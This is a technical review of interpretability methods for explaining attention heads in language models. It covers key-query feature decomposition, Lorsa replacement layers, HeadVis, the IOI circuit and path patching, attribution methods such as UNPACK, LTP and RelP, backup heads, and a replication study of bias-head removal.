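Lee and colleagues then studied how Llama 3.1-8B Instruct answers questions like "Which box is the jam in?" after reading a list of items and boxes. Some heads find the box using both the item's place in the list and its identity. Place took up two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten. Swapping either part of the key between the right box and a wrong one moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random directions had a negligible effect.

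Researchers could then split each attention score into parts for position and identity, plus an unexplained remainder. Where the position and identity directions overlap, the shared part counts toward whichever set they remove first, so the split partly depends on the order. In heads that pick out items of a requested category, such as fruits, swapping the category directions moved only part of the attention, so those heads must also use features that the contrast didn't capture. This method finds only the features we think to test, but an autoencoder might suggest others.

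### Replacing the attention layer

Another difficulty is that a head may do several jobs or share one job with other heads. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with Lorsa, a trained substitute for each attention layer. Each substitute has thousands of heads, each writing in a single direction, and only a few are active at each token. For Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 heads replace the original 32 in each layer, with at most 128 active per token.

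This approach takes more compute than the others. He et al. trained on 800 million tokens per model, and each substitute layer has eight times as many parameters as the original.

About a quarter of Lorsa's heads correspond to behavior spread over several original heads. On the prompt "36+62=", three Lorsa heads together identify the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. In 24 comparisons on Pythia-160M, Lorsa scored higher than autoencoder features on automated interpretability in 6, lower in 3, and the same in 15.

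Each Lorsa head has its own output direction, so we can expand the attention score behind one narrow behavior. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* does this for Qwen3-1.7B, listing the query features, key features and query-key feature pairs that contribute most to each Lorsa head's attention.

These lists explain the attention of Lorsa, the substitute for the original layer. He and colleagues trained Lorsa to reproduce the layer's output, so it may attend to different tokens, or to the same tokens for different reasons. Before relying on such an explanation, it is worth changing the listed features in the original model and checking that its attention changes as predicted.

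*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead retrains GPT-2 to attend more sparsely. On average, covering 90% of the attribution in the retrained model takes 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads. The simpler explanation applies to the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

Lorsa simplifies what a head writes but not how it computes where to attend. Groups of Lorsa heads share queries and keys as wide as the original ones, because narrower ones reproduced the layer less well. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues had similar trouble in *Progress on Attention* when they tried to rebuild attention patterns from a small number of one-dimensional query-key matches. These results are compatible with the single-direction signals in ACC++, because a head may need only one direction on a given prompt but use many across a large body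 of text.

### Checking a head's role on other text

None of this shows whether a head does the same thing on other inputs. HeadVis, a tool by Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), displays a head's attention across a large dataset and expands individual scores into feature pairs. Computing the patterns in advance takes a pass over the dataset, and the feature pairs require a trained dictionary (theirs has 10 million features). The public release includes the interface, but users must supply the code that runs their model.

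One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku was already known to measure line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. HeadVis showed that it also connects the pieces of long words and the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The feature pairs for individual years suggested that the head would connect the tokens of every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tested them all, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

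Luger and colleagues also examined the head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions. None of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It seems to have a broader role, matching content that earlier layers have marked as relevant with a position that is about to repeat it. The features differ between quizzes, sentiment labels and dialogues, but the head's key matrix maps them to similar directions. They think this is probably a single behavior, though they checked only a handful of examples and can't yet describe it precisely enough to test.

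Another head attends from a country to a place that doesn't belong to it. In 185 sentences of the form "{five cities} are all cities in {country}", each with one foreign city in the list, the country attended most to the foreign city 98% of the time. The pattern was much less clear on ordinary text. In one passage, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" with a weight of 0.87. The largest feature pair matched an "Ivory Coast" feature in the query with a "Zambian" feature at "a", which an earlier head had copied there from the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight to 0.08.

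## Testing which heads drive the output

A trace ranks heads by credit, but only an intervention can show whether the answer depends on the top-ranked heads. The IOI task in GPT-2 small is the best place to compare the two methods, because Wang and colleagues used interventions there to find both the heads that matter and the input through which each one influences the next.

### The IOI circuit

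On the Alice and Bob prompt, the circuit detects that "Bob" appears twice and steers attention away from it, so the model copies "Alice". The table lists the main heads by layer and head number, both counted from zero, so 8.6 means head 6 in layer 8.

| Heads | Act at | Attend to | Feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads (2.2, 4.11) | "went" | first "Bob" | keys of the induction heads |
| Duplicate-token heads (0.1, 3.0) | second "Bob" | first "Bob" | values of the S-Inhibition heads |
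| Induction heads (5.5, 6.9) | second "Bob" | "went" | values of the S-Inhibition heads |
| S-Inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | last position | second "Bob" | queries of the name movers |
| Name movers (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | last position | "Alice" | the logits |

The model detects the repetition in two ways. Duplicate-token heads attend directly from the second "Bob" to the first. Induction heads attend to "went" instead, because a previous-token head has added information there that the preceding word was "Bob". The S-Inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, the repeated name) copy the result to the last position, where it changes the name movers' queries so that these heads attend less to "Bob". On average, the name movers give 59% of their attention to the correct name.

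The S-Inhibition heads pass on two signals, one for which name was repeated and one for where it first appeared. To separate them, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with the same heads' outputs on altered sentences. The normal logit difference was 3.55. An unrelated name signal reduced it to 2.45, while a reversed position signal reduced it to −0.99, so the model preferred the wrong name. Reversing both gave −3.16. The position signal therefore matters more, which a list of the words that influenced the answer wouldn't show.

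If the mechanism works by detecting repetition, repeating both names should confuse the model. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses of a John and Mary prompt, and the model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence that repeated the subject instead left the error rate at 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the increase.

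### Path patching

Activation patching can show that head 8.6 matters, but not that it acts through the name movers' queries. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to test one link at a time. To test the link from 8.6 to the query of name mover 9.9, they would run the model four times:

1. Run the original prompt and store every head's output.
2. Run the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats, and store every head's output again.
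3. Run the original prompt with 8.6's output taken from the second run and every other head's output held at its value from the first. Record the query that 9.9 would compute.
4. Run the original prompt normally, except that 9.9 uses the recorded query, and measure the logit difference.

Holding the other heads fixed in the third run stops the change from reaching 9.9 through another head. The MLP layers still recompute their outputs, so an influence that passes only through MLPs counts as part of the link. In the fourth run, everything after 9.9 responds normally. Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

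The search began at the logits and worked backward. Patching the name movers' queries revealed the four S-Inhibition heads, and patching the S-Inhibition heads' values revealed the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching the S-Inhibition heads' keys also had some effect, but patching their queries had a negligible one.

They didn't patch the name movers' own keys and values. They argued that the value matrix simply copies names and that the key at "Alice" probably contains little about the task, because "Alice" comes early in the prompt. This is reasonable, since nothing at that position can depend on a later repetition, but they didn't measure it.

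### Recovering the links from a single run

Chen and colleagues tested whether their method, UNPACK, could find the same links without any interventions. UNPACK doesn't use gradients. It takes the credit that arrives at a head and divides it in proportion to what each input supplied. If credit I arrives at a head at position i, and c is what an earlier component wrote (after rescaling), then, ignoring bias terms,

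```
credit to token j            I_j = I · a_ij u_j / Σ_k a_ik u_k
to c through the key         ⅓ I_j · (q_i · c W_K) / (√d_h s_ij)
to c through the query       ⅓ I_j · (c W_Q · k_j) / (√d_h s_ij)
to c through the value       ⅓ I_j · (c W_V · v_j) / (v_j · v_j)
```

For the query, c comes from the attending position, while for the key and value it comes from the attended position. UNPACK labels each step with the input it used and repeats the procedure at every component that received credit, until it reaches the embeddings.

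These fractions can become very large when positive and negative terms nearly cancel. UNPACK therefore keeps each denominator at no less than 80% of the sum of the terms' absolute values. In the worked example, where the incoming credit is 0.9 and the three terms are 1.2, −0.3 and 0, it divides by 1.2 instead of 0.9. The tokens get 0.90, −0.23 and 0, so about a quarter of the credit is lost. Without this limit, token rankings on 15 test prompts were no better than chance.

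Because UNPACK doesn't use the slope of the softmax, a saturated head can still pass credit to its queries and keys. But UNPACK also credits score changes that don't affect the attention weights. Suppose another earlier component adds 1 to all three scores in the worked example. The attention weights stay the same, so removing that component changes nothing. Its gradient credit is zero, but UNPACK gives it about 0.07.

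UNPACK also uses the target word only for the first split. In later splits, it replaces the target in u_j with the attention layer's own output, so an input can get credit for supplying a part of that output unrelated to "Alice".

For each of 100 IOI prompts, Chen and colleagues started a trace at the receiving heads and ranked the earlier heads by credit through one input. The table gives the median rank of the best-placed head of each type. "Found" shows how often at least one head of that type appeared when they left out layer 0.

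| Receiving heads | Input | Sending heads | Rank without layer 0 | Rank with layer 0 | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | query | S-Inhibition | 1 | 3 | 100% |
| Name movers | key | S-Inhibition | 10 | 21 | 48% |
| S-Inhibition | value | duplicate-token | 1 | 1 | 95% |
| S-Inhibition | value | induction | 2 | 5 | 96% |
| Induction | key | previous-token | 3 | 7 | 98% |

The links that path patching established all rank near the top. The S-Inhibition heads rank first among the inputs to the name movers' queries but only tenth among the inputs to their keys. A single score per head would not show this difference. The ranking for keys agrees with the argument about early positions, but there is no path-patching measurement to compare it with.

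In the full rankings, duplicate-token heads rank first among the inputs to the induction heads' queries and appear there every time. But Wang and colleagues found no significant effect when they patched those queries. The duplicate-token heads evidently supply part of the query, though the answer doesn't seem to depend on it.

In five Pythia models, Chen and colleagues also compared the strength of connections with the effect of cutting them. They subtracted a component's output from the input of every later attention layer, or of every later MLP layer, and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. Within a layer, the rank correlation between connection strength and this effect averaged 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs. They chose five components per layer to cover the range of strengths, which probably makes the correlations higher than they would be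 for all components. The test measures how useful a component is in general, so it doesn't show that connection strength identifies the heads behind a particular answer.

### First-layer components and the matched control

The ranks get worse when layer 0 is included because its heads receive a lot of credit on every prompt. To identify such heads, Chen and colleagues repeated the traces on matched control prompts with three different names, in which no name is repeated. The table shows some heads' share of the credit on both kinds of prompt, summed over the query, key and value branches.

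| Sending head | Role in the circuit | Receiving heads | IOI prompts | Control prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | name movers | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 3.0 | duplicate-token | S-Inhibition | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| 5.5 | induction | S-Inhibition | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| 4.11 | previous-token | induction | 2.9% | 0.5% |
| 0.8 | none | name movers | 13.3% | 13.6% |
| 0.1 | duplicate-token | S-Inhibition | 10.8% | 14.7% |

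Head 0.8 isn't part of the circuit, but it gets nine times as much credit from the name movers as head 8.6 does. Only the control shows that this credit has nothing to do with the repeated name. Chen and colleagues suggest that layer-0 components act like a bias term, contributing much the same thing whatever the task. Part of their credit may also come from raising many attention scores at once, which UNPACK counts even when the attention weights don't change.

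The same pattern holds for how often heads appear. In layers 2 to 6, heads on the established links appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the control prompts. For the strongest heads outside those links, the drop was at most 19 points in any layer.

This control tests only whether a component's credit depends on the detail that changed, not whether the model needs the component. Wang and colleagues included head 0.1 in the circuit as a duplicate-token head, but its share of the credit rises on the control prompts. They also found that when they removed MLP layers one at a time, the first was the only one the model couldn't do without. A component can therefore receive steady credit on every prompt and still be necessary.

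Some tasks, such as the prompts about the year a war ended, have no obvious control. Chen and colleagues used these prompts to check four groups of links that earlier research had established by path patching. The best-ranked link in each group had a median rank between 2 and 3.5 without layer-0 components, and between 4 and 10 with them. Without matched prompts, the researchers couldn't tell how much of the layer-0 credit was specific to this task.

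### Removing the components that LTP ranks highest

Jantsch and colleagues used ablation to test LTP's rankings of heads and neurons. The baseline in the third column ranks heads by the size of their activations and ignores the target word. Each number is the total score, which is recovery minus disruption.

| Model and task | LTP | Activation size | Attribution patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Known 1000 | 123.5 | 92.8 | 81.4 |
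| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 86.9 | 92.9 | 84.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, Known 1000 | 136.5 | 90.2 | 120.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, IOI | 127.2 | 90.9 | 76.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, Known 1000 | 104.4 | 72.0 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, IOI | 54.9 | 82.5 | 32.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Known 1000 | 187.6 | 70.0 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, IOI | 126.9 | 76.4 | 54.1 |

LTP did better in six of these eight comparisons, often by a wide margin, but did worse than activation size on IOI in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. In GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had higher recovery on both tasks, although LTP restored the original probability with fewer components.

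Surprisingly, such a crude baseline can win, probably because it favors heads over neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads and more than 450,000 neurons, and the IOI task depends heavily on moving names between positions, so keeping the most active heads may preserve most of what the task requires. A high score on this test doesn't prove that a method explains why the model output a particular name.

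Jantsch and colleagues attribute the loss in Llama-3.1-8B to approximation errors and the single-logit target. The path weights also matter, since other weights in their sweep on the same task raised LTP's total to as high as 153. But choosing weights after seeing the results would give LTP an unfair advantage over a baseline with nothing to tune.

Disruption hardly affects these totals, so they are almost entirely recovery scores. On IOI in Llama-3.1-8B, a random ranking has a disruption score of 21.9, but every other method scores below 1, including several with poor recovery. Removing the top-ranked parts destroys the answer whether or not the ranking is good.

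Recovery can exceed 100 when the removed components oppose the answer. The maximum is 200 if the model originally gave the answer a probability of 50%, and 111 if it gave 90%. This makes it risky to compare scores between models. The gap between Qwen2.5-32B's 188 and Qwen3-4B's 104 may partly reflect different starting probabilities.

### Agreement with activation patching

Jantsch and colleagues also compared LTP with activation patching, using 200 IOI prompts and all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.80. Of the 20 heads with the highest LTP scores, 14 were also in the top 20 by patching. Two random sets of 20 heads would share fewer than one head on average.

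The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39. About 900 of the heads had a negligible effect when patched, so their order is mostly noise. Among the heads with a real effect, the rank correlation was 0.905 and the signs always agreed.

That last result is less useful in practice than it sounds, because we know which heads have a real effect only after patching them. The overlap in the top 20 better describes what someone using LTP would see. A shortlist of 20 heads would leave out six of the 20 that mattered most, so it makes sense to patch a longer list.

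*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) tests a related method against activation patching in eight models with up to 7 billion parameters. Like attribution patching, RelP multiplies the change in an activation between two prompts by a coefficient from one backward pass, but it computes that coefficient with relevance propagation instead of the ordinary gradient. RelP freezes attention weights and scaling factors, and handles MLP activation curves and gates as LTP does.

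On 100 pairs of IOI prompts in which the two names swap roles, RelP matched activation patching better than attribution patching did. The largest gap highlighted in the paper is for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation with activation patching was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs.

In the IOI circuit, the S-Inhibition heads work by changing where other heads attend. A method that freezes attention can miss this link and still have a high correlation, because the correlation measures overall agreement across components. The results suggest that most of attribution patching's error on this task came from MLP and normalization layers, which RelP handles differently. RelP is therefore a good choice for ranking MLP outputs, but a method that also follows queries and keys is safer for finding heads like 8.6.

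RelP did about as well as Integrated Gradients at finding circuits of autoencoder features for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. Integrated Gradients needed ten steps for each estimate, whereas RelP needed one backward pass.

### When other heads compensate

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads make the largest direct contributions to the correct answer. Later heads and other heads that had previously contributed little made up for the loss. Wang and colleagues called eight of them backup name movers. Even head 10.7, which normally lowers the score of the name it attends to, began to help.

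Path patching from the name movers to the logits gives a large effect because it holds the other heads fixed. Removing the name movers lets the backup heads compensate, so the effect is small. Both results are correct, but only the second includes the backup heads' response. A trace is closer to path patching here, since it describes the contributions in the original run. The backup heads contributed little in that run, so the trace attributes little of the output to them.

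Here, whole heads change what they do, unlike redundancy inside one softmax, where attention shifts between tokens with similar values. Softening the softmax in the backward pass doesn't solve this problem, because the trace would have to predict behavior that never occurred in the recorded run. Running the trace again after removing the name movers would show which heads replaced them. Wang and colleagues did the equivalent with path patching. They suspect that training with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, led the model to compensate, but they didn't test this.

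Backup heads also make it hard to know when a circuit is complete. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, the circuit kept 87% of the original logit difference. But if a circuit is complete, removing the same heads from it and from the full model should also have similar effects. A search found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the full model as much as 3.09 apart in logit difference, compared with the full model's original difference of 3.56.

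### Rival words and unnatural activations

Depending on the target, a trace can also miss a head that affects the output. A trace of the "Alice" logit gives no credit to a head that only lowers the "Bob" logit, but removing that head can greatly change the probability of "Alice". For example, suppose the "Alice" logit is 2 higher than the "Bob" logit entirely because of this head. If we ignore all other words, removing the head reduces the probability of "Alice" from 88% to 50%.

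Zero ablation can cause the opposite error. If later layers rely on a head's constant output, setting that output to zero may make the answer wrong, even though the head did not help distinguish "Alice" from "Bob".

Wang and colleagues replaced head outputs with averages instead of zeros, which removed only information about the names. They took each average over sentences with three unrelated names, built from the same template so that each position kept its grammatical role. Averaging over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the information that a name repeats, hiding part of the circuit's contribution.

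Recovery tests with zero ablation are especially unnatural because they remove nearly the whole model at once. Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge this and offer their comparison with activation patching as a response. The comparison covers only attention heads, on one task in one model, so it doesn't settle whether the neuron rankings are reliable.

### The study of "bias heads"

Alam examined a method meant to find heads responsible for social bias. The method prompts a model with questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, and labels each response unfair if it picks a group and fair if it declines to pick one. It then scores each head by how strongly its output points along a reference direction taken from the response, and removes heads that score high on unfair responses but not on fair ones.

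Alam tried to reproduce the method on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At first, the heads seemed to respond to answer length, since picking a group takes fewer words than declining to pick one. A ranking of Qwen's heads based only on answer length correlated at −0.95 with the ranking based on fairness, and further correlational checks supported this explanation.

An experiment then ruled out this explanation. Alam asked Qwen the same 60 questions with four different prompts, including one asking for a short answer and one asking for a detailed explanation. With the short-answer prompt, length explained only 1% of the variation in the scores of the selected heads. Across all responses, the choice of prompt explained 64%, more than length and the fairness label combined.

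The scores also could not be tied to fairness, because they could not distinguish a head that responds to bias from one that responds to the word "women". With the short-answer prompt, responses labelled unfair named one of the groups and responses labelled fair almost never did, so the label matched the presence of a group's name in 59 of 60 cases.

Asking the model to reason step by step also changed which heads ranked highest. In Qwen, the correlation between the rankings from direct and step-by-step answers was only 0.29 to 0.49, even after correcting for noise. These figures are rough because just nine unfair step-by-step responses were usable. They are still a reason to repeat any head ranking with differently worded prompts before drawing conclusions about a model.

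Removing the selected heads didn't reduce unfairness. On 80 new questions, the share of unfair answers went from 0.76 to 0.78 in Qwen and from 0.71 to 0.80 in Llama, and neither change was statistically significant. Alam also removed the heads that scored high on fair responses but not on unfair ones. Across both models, 21 answers changed from declining to picking a group and none changed the other way. Removing about ten heads can therefore have a detectable effect, which makes it more convincing that the original selection failed.

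With another version of the selection, 31% of Llama's responses no longer fit either label. Alam excluded the result as damage to the model, even though unfairness appeared to fall by 0.13. Counting those responses as "not unfair" would have made the result look like an improvement.

Alam removed ten random sets of heads from the same layers as the selected ones. In Qwen, unfairness rates ranged from 0.64 to 1.00 across the nine sets whose removal left the responses usable. A comparison with only one random set could therefore have made the selected heads look helpful or harmful, depending on the set.

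### An order for testing

The first step is to rank the heads, using a logit difference as the target if there is an obvious rival answer. Nanda recommends using fast approximations to find candidates, then checking the best ones with real activation patching. Missing an important head at this stage is worse than including an unimportant one, which patching will rule out, so the shortlist should be longer than the number of heads you expect to matter.

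Next, look at how each candidate influences later heads. To estimate the strength of one link, take the dot product of the earlier head's output with the later head's query-path, key-path or value-path target, kept separate instead of added together:

```
credit through the query = (earlier head's output at i) · (later head's query-path target at i)
credit through the key   = (earlier head's output at j) · (later head's key-path target at j)
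credit through the value = (earlier head's output at j) · (later head's value-path target at j)
```

Here the targets include the scaling factors, and all path weights are 1. If the credit of 8.6 comes mainly from the name movers' queries, those queries are the ones to patch next. Computing the credit from the change in the earlier head's output between two prompts, instead of from the output itself, gives a linear estimate of path patching that omits any influence through the MLPs in between. Saturated attention can make the query and key credits misleadingly small, so a low credit isn't enough to rule out a link.

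The next step is to run the same trace on matched prompts that lack the feature of interest. For IOI, this means replacing the repeated name with a third one. If a head's credit stays the same, as head 0.8's does, that credit doesn't explain how the model handles the repetition. Such a head is still worth patching before discarding it, since head 0.1 would fail this check too. If different wordings can elicit the same answer, the trace should cover several of them.

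Patching the remaining candidates comes only after this step. It is practical at this stage because twenty heads need only twenty extra forward passes per pair of prompts. Nanda estimated that patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL would take about 30,000 times as much computation as attribution patching.

Patching a head's activation from a prompt with the right answer into one with the wrong answer tests whether that activation is enough to change the result. Patching in the other direction tests whether the model can still answer correctly without it. If backup heads can take over, an activation may be enough to produce the answer without being necessary for it.

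It helps to patch the top heads together as well as one at a time, and to compare the group's result with those of at least ten random groups of the same size from the same layers. If the task involves longer responses, reading some of them shows whether the model still writes normally. If patching the whole group has little effect despite its high credit, the next step is to run the trace again with the patch in place. Heads whose credit rises sharply are probably compensating, and the next patch should include them.
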